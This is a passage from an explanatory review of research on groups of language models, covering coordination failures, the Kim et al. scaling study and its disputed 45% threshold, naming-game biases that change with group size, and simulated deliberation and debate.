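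Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) observed such collisions in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, which tested teams of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had a programming job with twenty subtasks. When members chose their own subtasks, they edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work and started functions before their prerequisites existed. The median run had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when each member worked on preassigned subtasks.

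Dependencies between steps also limit how much time a group can save. By Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work can proceed in parallel, s members can finish at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. For five members, the limit is 3.6 when p is 0.9 and 1.2 when p is 0.2. On the jobs with the most dependencies, teams with fixed subtasks were on average 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

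### One agent and four kinds of group

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) is the largest comparison of final results. (This is a different Kim from the one who measured how often models choose the same wrong answer.) The first version, from December 2025, covered nine models, four benchmarks and five designs, or 180 configurations in total. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5.

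The benchmarks were Finance Agent (50 questions for a junior analyst), BrowseComp-Plus (100 searches across many web pages), PlanCraft (100 crafting tasks in Minecraft) and WorkBench (100 office tasks involving email, calendars and similar tools). A 2026 revision added 80 configurations on 20 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 20 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench.

In the single-agent design, one model does all the work and can look back at everything it has seen. The four group designs differ in who sees what and who checks whom:

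- **Independent:** three members work separately and never see one another's work. A final step merges their results, and nobody checks them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides the task among three members, reads their results and checks them before the next round. The members communicate only with the coordinator.
- **Decentralised:** three members read and challenge one another's findings over three rounds, then settle on a result. This is debate with tools.
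- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs and checks the work, but members can also message one another.

All five designs had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues also report that they matched the number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt.

### Large gains in finance and large losses in planning

The success rates on the four original benchmarks, averaged over the nine models, were:

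| Benchmark | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues express the changes as percentages of the single agent's score, from +80.8% in finance to −70.0% in planning. In percentage points, these are a gain of 28 and a loss of 40. They explain the difference by how the tasks divide. A financial question splits into parts that members can research separately, such as revenue, costs and market comparisons, while in planning each crafting step changes the materials available for the next.

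In finance, the independent group also did much better than a single agent, so about 20 of the 28 points came without any communication. Most of the gain may therefore come from working on the question three times and merging the results. That leaves about eight points for coordination, but this estimate is imprecise because the benchmark has only 50 questions.

The single agent may also have been allowed fewer steps. The paper's main text describes equal limits on total steps, but its appendix limits the single agent to 10 steps per task. Three decentralised members could take 27 (three rounds of three steps each), and three members under a coordinator could take 45. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore classes the study's budgets as only approximately matched. The difference weakens the finance result, since a single agent with more steps might have found more, but strengthens the planning result,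 because the groups lost despite having more steps available.

On BrowseComp-Plus, all seven groups that had a coordinator and mixed strong and weak models scored lower than copies of the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. Six decentralised mixtures scored 2 points higher on average. The baseline for the Claude results is uncertain, however. A group with Sonnet 3.7 as coordinator and Sonnet 4.5 as the other members scored 42%. The paper compares this with 43% for copies of Sonnet 4.5 in one place and 32% in another.

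### How a fixed budget shrinks

Coordination overhead is the number of extra turns a group takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns. A turn is one step of reasoning and response. The averages were:

| Design | Success | Turns | Overhead | Tokens per turn | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 667 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 421 | 17.2 |
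| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 184 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 173 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 108 | 5.1 |

The number of tokens per turn is 4,800 divided by the number of turns. If the totals are equal, a hybrid group has less than a sixth as many tokens per turn as a single agent, and it has to use some of them for messages.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of turns in a group of n agents:

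T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

With a fixed budget of 4,800 tokens, this gives:

| Agents | Tokens per agent | Turns | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 5.5 | 877 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 23.6 | 204 |
| 6 | 800 | 68.5 | 70 |
| 10 | 480 | 156.7 | 31 |

Each of ten agents would have about two dozen words per turn, too few to describe a search result and decide what to do with it. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents in groups larger than three or four can each do too little reasoning.

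The formula is a weak basis for that limit because it comes from the averages of a few designs, which mixes the effects of group size and communication rules. Independent and decentralised groups both had three members, but the independent groups averaged 11.4 turns and the decentralised groups 26.1. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the centralised design with Gemini 2.5 Pro showed diminishing returns only after five.

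The real token budgets were probably not equal either. The paper reports that the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralised group, although their success rates were almost the same. If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per 1,000 tokens would also have been almost the same. The tables therefore show what a strict budget would do to a growing group, but the groups in the experiment may have had more tokens.

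### What the error factor of 17.2 measures

The study claims that groups amplify errors 17.2 times when members work independently and 4.4 times when a coordinator checks their work. The first version defines this factor as the group's probability of failure divided by the single agent's. But the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so the ratio could not exceed 1.9 even if a group failed on every task. The success rates above give ratios of 1.18 for the independent groups and 1.01 for the centralised ones.

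According to the revised version, the larger numbers come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' working records, and failed tasks have a separate measure. The pattern on the paper's third measure, the rate of factual errors, differs from the other two. Independent groups made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while the other three designs made 22.7% fewer on average. The factor of 4.4 therefore doesn't mean that adding a coordinator makes wrong results four times as common.

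The proposed mechanism, errors that spread unchecked, also fits the independent design poorly, because its members never read one another's work and so cannot pass mistakes on. Three members can at most triple the chance that at least one of them makes a given mistake, even if the final step keeps every mistake it receives. The evidence for checking is that the design without any checks had the lowest success rate on all four benchmarks.

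Kim and colleagues also included the error factor in a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from properties of the model, task and design. In the revised version, the factor's own term is not significant (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the number of tools was significant in the first version (p = 0.007) but no longer is (p = 0.332). Its interaction with the single agent's score remains significant (p = 0.022).

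These terms can't show which feature of a design causes its failures. Each design has one value for each of five measures (errors, overhead, messages, redundancy and efficiency), and those values are the same for every benchmark. Five designs allow only four independent comparisons, so the data can't separate the direct effects of the five measures. Efficiency is also partly circular as a predictor, because it is the design's success rate divided by its relative number of turns.

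### Predicting the winner without predicting the score

In cross-validation, which tests the equation on configurations left out of the fit, the equation explained about 51% of the variation in success rates with four benchmarks. With six benchmarks and the same measure of model capability, this fell to 37%. Yet Kim and colleagues report that the equation correctly predicts the best design for 87% of held-out configurations.

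Both figures can be right, because choosing the best design only requires ranking the designs correctly. Suppose the equation predicts 60% for a centralised group and 50% for a single agent, and the real scores are 40% and 30%. Both predictions are 20 points too high, but the centralised group is still the correct choice. Errors that affect all designs equally lower the share of variation explained without changing which design ranks first.

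The held-out configurations also came from benchmarks used to fit the equation. A rule that simply chose single agents for PlanCraft and coordinators for finance would make many of the same choices. That rule would be a more demanding comparison than the two in the paper, random choice (20%) and a model based on capability alone (54%). Google's summary, by Kim and Liu (2026), overstates the result as identifying the best design for "87% of unseen tasks". The revised paper acknowledges that it is difficult to predict success rates with the equation on a benchmark left out of the fit.

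Three newer models provided a harder test on BrowseComp-Plus. The predicted and actual success rates, in per cent, were:

| Design | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.1 | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| Independent | 41.3 | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| Centralised | 48.0 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Decentralised | 49.6 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 56.0 | 39 | 44 | 40 |

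The equation predicted every time that the hybrid design would do best, but it never did. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid design scored six points lower than a single agent. The equation also predicted that a single agent would beat the centralised and decentralised groups, but both groups beat the single agent with all three models. It correctly predicted whether a group would do better or worse than a single agent in three of twelve comparisons. Kim and colleagues emphasise the average error of 7.7 points, which is modest, but a user choosing a design needs to know whether a group will beat a single agent.

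### Where the 45% threshold comes from

The study's best-known practical rule is that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule comes from the two regression terms that contain the number of agents. One has a positive coefficient (0.040 in the revised equation), and the other, which multiplies the number of agents by the single agent's score, has a negative one (−0.236), as Yang and Shi (2026) explain in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* The two terms cancel out when the single agent's score is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, standard deviations above average, which corresponds to about 45%.

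This calculation holds overhead, messages and every other property constant. In practice, all of them change when a group replaces a single agent, so the equation's predictions for the two may cross at a point other than 45%.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The negative term has a p-value of 0.105 after accounting for the dependence between results from the same benchmark, and it is also not significant after correction for the number of terms tested. The term for the single agent's score remains significant (p = 0.004), which is why Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding. But that term is positive, meaning that configurations do better where a single agent does better. This is unsurprising and doesn't show that groups lose their advantage.

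The two added benchmarks test the threshold more directly. Kim and colleagues report that in 15 of 16 cases it correctly predicted whether the best of the four groups would beat the single agent. The published table lists 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Fifteen fit the rule, one contradicts it, one is a tie, and in one the single agent scored exactly 45%.

Choosing the best of four groups after seeing the results favours the groups, especially when each score comes from only 20 tasks. The average score of the four groups was lower than the single agent's in all nine combinations where the single agent scored at least 45%, and higher in six of the nine where it scored less. The evidence for the rule is therefore stronger where it discourages groups than where it recommends them.

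Chance alone also produces some of this pattern. A single agent that was unlucky gets a low score and makes the group look good, while a lucky one does the reverse. Yang and Shi prove that if a share λ of the variation in single agents' scores reflects real differences, and the group's gain truly changes by β for each point of capability, the measured slope approaches

λβ − (1 − λ).

If λ is 0.8 and the gain doesn't depend on capability, the slope is −0.2, so each extra 10 points in the single agent's measured score appears to reduce the group's gain by two points. In Yang and Shi's simulations of the original check, a match in 15 of 16 cases occurred 4% of the time with a real effect and 1% of the time without one, so such a match is only modest evidence for the rule.

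To see why a crossing point can still exist, suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong member becomes right with probability a, and a right member becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of members are right, the expected change in p is (1 − p)a − pb, which is positive only when p is below a/(a + b). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this threshold assuming that a and b are constant. If a is 18% and b is 22%, the threshold is 45%. In the debates among Qwen copies on MMLU-Hard, a was 18.9% and b was 12.9%, which gives a threshold of 59%. There is no reason to expect the same threshold for every model, task and protocol.

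The claims have become more cautious since the first version, which called its equation "the first universal equation for agentic systems". According to Yang and Shi, the researchers now present the threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal law. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

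### Newer models and a simulated customer

Tests on newer models agree with the rule above 45%, but below 45% their results conflict with each other. In the BrowseComp-Plus test, the two Gemini 3 models scored 34% and 36% alone, and their best groups gained 14 points, as the rule predicts. Yang and Shi found no such gain in customer service.

The experiments used τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The centralised group had a coordinator that spoke to the customer, a second member that used the database and a third that advised on company policy. The models were small or mid-sized and came from 2025 and 2026, and most configurations had 50 tasks with three attempts at each. The group could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent needed for a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile).

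In two configurations, both on phone company tasks, the single agent scored clearly below the 45% threshold. GPT-5 nano fell from 32.7% alone to 19.3% as a group, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34.0% to 12.0%. Near the threshold, GPT-5 nano went from 42.7% to 45.3% on airline tasks, a change within the margin of error. All the single agents clearly above 45% did better than their groups. That fits the rule, but it would also happen if groups did worse than single agents at every level of ability.

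The token limit explains part of the loss. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on the phone tasks fell from 91.3% as a single agent to 10.7% as a group, and 68% of the group conversations ran out of tokens. But only 33% of the conversations that finished succeeded. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three configurations below or near 45%, the group at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens in the median conversation.

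The group also had a serious design fault. The coordinator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and when the database member was ordered to change data, it followed the order exactly only 25% of the time. Yang and Shi had planned to fix these problems and repeat the experiment, but they did not rerun the full set. A better coordinator might have done well. The experiment also tested only one design, while Kim and colleagues' rule concerns the best of four.

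The group's advantage also depended on which model simulated the customer. On airline tasks, GPT-5 nano's group scored 2.7 points higher than the single agent when GPT-5.2 played the customer, as in the main experiment, and 10 points higher when GPT-4.1 did. Because the effect is so sensitive to the customer's behaviour, a user would have to test both designs on real conversations, whatever the single agent's score.

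## Group size and discussion when there is no correct answer

The comparisons so far have used an answer key or a judge of quality to measure whether a group did better or worse than one model. Some questions have neither, such as whether a town should close a street to cars, or which of two equally good names to give a new file. A group can still do worse on these questions in ways researchers can measure. It may lose some of the variety in its members' views, settle on a preference that no member showed alone, or argue at length without anyone changing position.

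How much each of these matters depends on the group's purpose. Losing variety harms a panel meant to collect objections, but not a team choosing a file name. When there is no correct answer, agreement is a poor measure of quality. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement can come from imitation or from one member dominating the rest.

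### A game of matching words

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) covers the widest range of group sizes. It uses the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. In each step, two randomly chosen members of a group each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each member's memory holds its last five encounters, including both words and the points. The members aren't told that they belong to a larger group, and there is no reward for agreement across the whole group.

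Each group consisted of copies of one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B, all from 2024 and early 2025. The 11 word pairs included "his" and "her", "short" and "tall", and "straight" and "gay".

Running thousands of copies directly would have cost too much. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, a member has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers measured the probability that a model picks each word given each memory, then drew choices from these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. They ran 1,000 simulations for most settings.

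According to the study's 2025 preprint, the stored probabilities closely matched the choices Phi-4 made when it wrote its answers. The two differed significantly for 4 of 64 memories, about as many as chance would produce. Direct runs of whole groups gave similar results, but with 20 to 50 runs per group size, they could have missed differences of ten points or more.

### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

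Flint and colleagues compared a model's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word the whole group settled on. They use the term "collective bias" for the additional imbalance that arises from interaction. Among groups of 24, some amplified a preference the model already had, some developed a strong preference although the model's first choice was neutral, and others usually settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured.

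Two copies of a neutral model can form a biased pair. Suppose each copy first picks word A half the time and word B otherwise, and both keep using a word once they have matched on it. On the first try, they match on A in 25% of games, on B in 25%, and fail to match in 50%. Now suppose that after a mismatch, each copy picks A 60% of the time. On each later try, they match on A with probability 0.36 and on B with probability 0.16, and otherwise try again. Of the games that start with a mismatch, 0.36/0.52, or 69%, end on A. Overall, the pair settles on A in 25% + 0.5 × 69%, or about 60%, of games.

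By the same calculation, a pair can reverse the preference its members start with. If each copy first picks A 60% of the time but picks B 70% of the time after a mismatch, the pair settles on B in 57% of games. A majority vote on the first choices could only strengthen the preference for A.

In this example, each copy was already biased in how it reacts to a mismatch, but a test of first choices would not detect this. The same is true of the simulations, which use only one model's measured reactions. Testing a single copy with invented histories would therefore reveal much of what a group will do.

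### From two members to ten thousand

Larger groups settled on the favoured word more reliably. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was:

| Members | Runs ending on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can spread either word to everyone. In a large group, such accidents average out, and the model's typical reactions decide the result. Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with an equation for the share x_k of members whose memory is in state k:

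dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that a member with memory i moves to memory k after meeting another with memory j. The equation is deterministic, so a group that starts with empty memories always follows the same path.

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Size could also change which word won. A single Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so testing one copy or a group of four would have given the wrong prediction for a group of ten. For two other word pairs, many large Llama groups never settled on either word.

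The direction of the bias depended on the model too. Groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although the four models' first choices were nearly the same.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected to an earlier naming-game study by some of the same researchers. They argued that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result, and that the rules almost guarantee agreement if members discard other words after a match. In their reply (2025), the researchers who ran that study accept that training data can shape such results but not that this rules out real group dynamics. The second objection doesn't apply to the 2026 simulations, because members discard only their oldest encounter. Recognising the game could explain why groups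 agree, but not why four models with similar first choices settle on different words.

### What carries over to a discussion

In the naming game, members are rewarded directly for matching, get full points whichever of the two words they settle on, and exchange no arguments. In a deliberation, members give reasons, usually see the whole conversation, and may have good grounds to go on disagreeing. The thresholds of 2 and 10,000 therefore don't show how large a panel that discusses policy should be.

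Members who react to one another can produce a result that their separate answers don't predict, and this result can change with group size. Adding members can also make the outcome more predictable without making it better. When Flint and colleagues had members give short reasons for their choices, groups still developed biases that grew with size, but the researchers say that reversals in this setting need more testing.

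### Five models in place of a citizens' assembly

*Can LLMs deliberate?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes DelibSim, a simulation that is much closer to real deliberation. Groups of five models discussed 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered, including climate policy, health care and a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes the set-up in more detail. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all from 2025, and most groups were made up of copies of one model. In a third of the 1,980 runs, the models only answered a survey twice, without a discussion.

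The models' conversations scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of respect, justification and engagement, close to the 2.98 scored by people in a European deliberative poll.

The groups' views were much less varied, however. Before and after two rounds of discussion, each member rated a list of statements about the topic and ranked several policies. DelibSim treats each member's answers as a point in space and measures the average distance between pairs of members:

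| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in the assemblies | 18.78 | 17.57 |
| Models told only to deliberate | 6.56 | 6.93 |
| Models also given rules for good deliberation | 6.51 | 6.77 |

The models started with about a third as much variety as the people. The people moved about 6% closer together, while the models moved 4% to 6% further apart. Both changes are small compared with the gap in variety between people and models.

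The set-up made low variety in the first survey likely, because copies of one model received the same instructions with sampling randomness set to zero. Answers that start so close together also have little room to converge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because groups in which every member was a different model started at only about 9.5, half the human figure.

It is also unclear whether moving apart is worse. Flechtner interprets the convergence among people as a sign that they combined their perspectives, but people who followed the most confident speaker would also converge. A second measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, is more informative. For each pair of members, it compares the correlation between their ratings of the statements with the correlation between their policy rankings. If the correlations are 0.8 and 0.5, the difference is 0.3 and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.3,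 or 0.4. Members can disagree about policy and still score highly, as long as they disagree about the reasons to a similar degree.

Discussion raised this index by about 0.10 among people and 0.03 among models given the detailed instructions. The gain for models was not reliable across topics. Their index rose most for the Fremantle bridge and fell for Swiss health care and a debate about begging in Uppsala.

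In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave each member a viewpoint derived from real participants' answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human level, but didn't improve the index. The human level was easy to exceed because each group had one member for each of five clusters of opinion, and some clusters contained only one or two people. Instructions can therefore make a group's starting views more varied, but the discussion may not benefit.

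### More personas, more rounds

Every DelibSim group had five members, so the benchmark can't show what adding members would contribute. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) varied the number of personas, or assigned characters, on 100 open questions about subjects such as religion, gender and the economy. It tested seven models, including versions of Gemini, Kimi and Qwen.

Going from 5 to 20 personas added many new opinions but barely changed the average distance between opinions. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another. By comparison, two random halves of the same set of answers would differ by about 30%. DelibSim also measures average distance, so its results could miss the benefit of a larger group that covers more views.

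Yao's results partly favour discussion. Five personas who talked for three rounds produced more widely spread opinions than five who each answered once. But with all seven models, five personas who each answered three times alone produced more kinds of opinion than the discussion did. Assigning personas raised the number of kinds by 82% when they answered three times alone and by only 15% when they could read one another's answers. About half of the kinds of opinion each method produced were missing from the other's results, even after allowing for chance, so a user who wants a wide range of views could run both.

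### Loud disagreement and unchanged answers

Models in a group can also sound more divided than they are. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The groups were drawn from three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

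In each turn, a member wrote a reply, stated how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and recorded its own current answer. The other members saw only the reply. The member was either instructed to look for common ground, instructed to test the other position hard, or given no instruction about tone.

The table shows how often members of two-member groups strongly agreed with the other's message, and how often members of either group size ended with a different answer from their first, in per cent:

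| Available members | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, hostile | Changed answer, two members | Changed answer, three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Terra | 92.3 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Luna, Terra, Sol | 81.0 | 19.3 | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| Terra, Qwen, Inkling | 70.7 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

Tone had a very large effect on stated agreement, and a separate model that read the replies mostly confirmed this. But 92.2% to 96.6% of the final answers were the same as the initial ones. Each member had fewer turns in the three-member debates, so the lower rates there don't show that adding a third member makes the others less likely to change position.

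Members often agreed from the start, so many had no reason to change their answers. Qian therefore secretly told one member of a mixed pair to oppose whatever the other had just said. The other member then leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7%, but changed its answer only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debate. The opposing argument did have some effect on Qwen, which rated its own earlier statement 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.76 when neutral filler replaced the argument.

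### Changing sides without hearing anyone

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found that opinions shifted far more. They gave models the personas of Korean citizens and put six in each discussion, three on each side of a policy question. Across six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, 35% to 50% of members changed sides within three rounds.

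Yet most of this movement did not depend on the discussion. When each member saw only its own earlier statements, the groups ended with nearly the same split as they did with discussion in five of the six models. This is a problem for any measure that treats movement as a response to other members. Pitre and colleagues, for example, count a member as responsive when it moves closer to the others' previous average, but a member could do that without seeing their statements.

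A comparison with a real event gave similar results. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Support for resuming was 59.3% before the final three-day session and 59.2% after it. Jang and colleagues simulated 498 members from real survey records. After the simulated discussions, support ranged from 31% to 49% depending on the model. When members never saw one another's statements, support was within nine points of these levels. The real session also had experts and moderators, which the simulation lacked.

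Qian's members may have been steadier because their initial answers stayed in view throughout the debate. Jang and colleagues asked for members' positions privately and kept the answers out of the conversation. When they restated a member's starting position in a single line, far fewer members changed sides. Qian also found that Qwen was more likely to choose its initial answer when that answer was in the text (93.0%) than when it saw only the question (45.9%).

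### Conformity on facts and firmness on opinions

Qian's result looks very different from those of debates on factual questions, where members often give up correct answers. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, for instance, when only one member had the correct answer, the group lost it 46% to 51% of the time.

The percentages differ partly because they count different cases. The factual figure covers only groups in which one member was right and the others were wrong. Qian's figure covers all members, including those whose partner already agreed with them. If two members start with the same answer on 80% of questions and never change it, and each switches 25% of the time when they disagree, only 5% of all answers change.

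The groups differed in other ways too. Members of Qian's groups faced only one or two others and didn't have to reach a joint answer, whereas many factual debates put one member against a larger majority or end in a vote. Many of the factual experiments also used small models from 2024. Members' ability to see their own earlier answers is less likely to explain the different results, because members of factual debates can usually see theirs too.

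The type of question may still matter, because a member can find its own mistake by checking a calculation, but an argument about values rarely proves anyone wrong. Instructions matter for both types of question. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that they change how often members withhold a differing opinion, much as tone changed what the members in Qian's study said.

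Jang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that members don't always defer to their peers on opinions. They showed each simulated member of the nuclear panel the same opposing argument under different labels. In all six models, fewer members changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. When it was labeled as the member's own previous statement, 81% to 93% changed sides. None of these studies gave the same models both factual and opinion questions under the same rules, so it remains unknown how much of the difference comes from the type of question.
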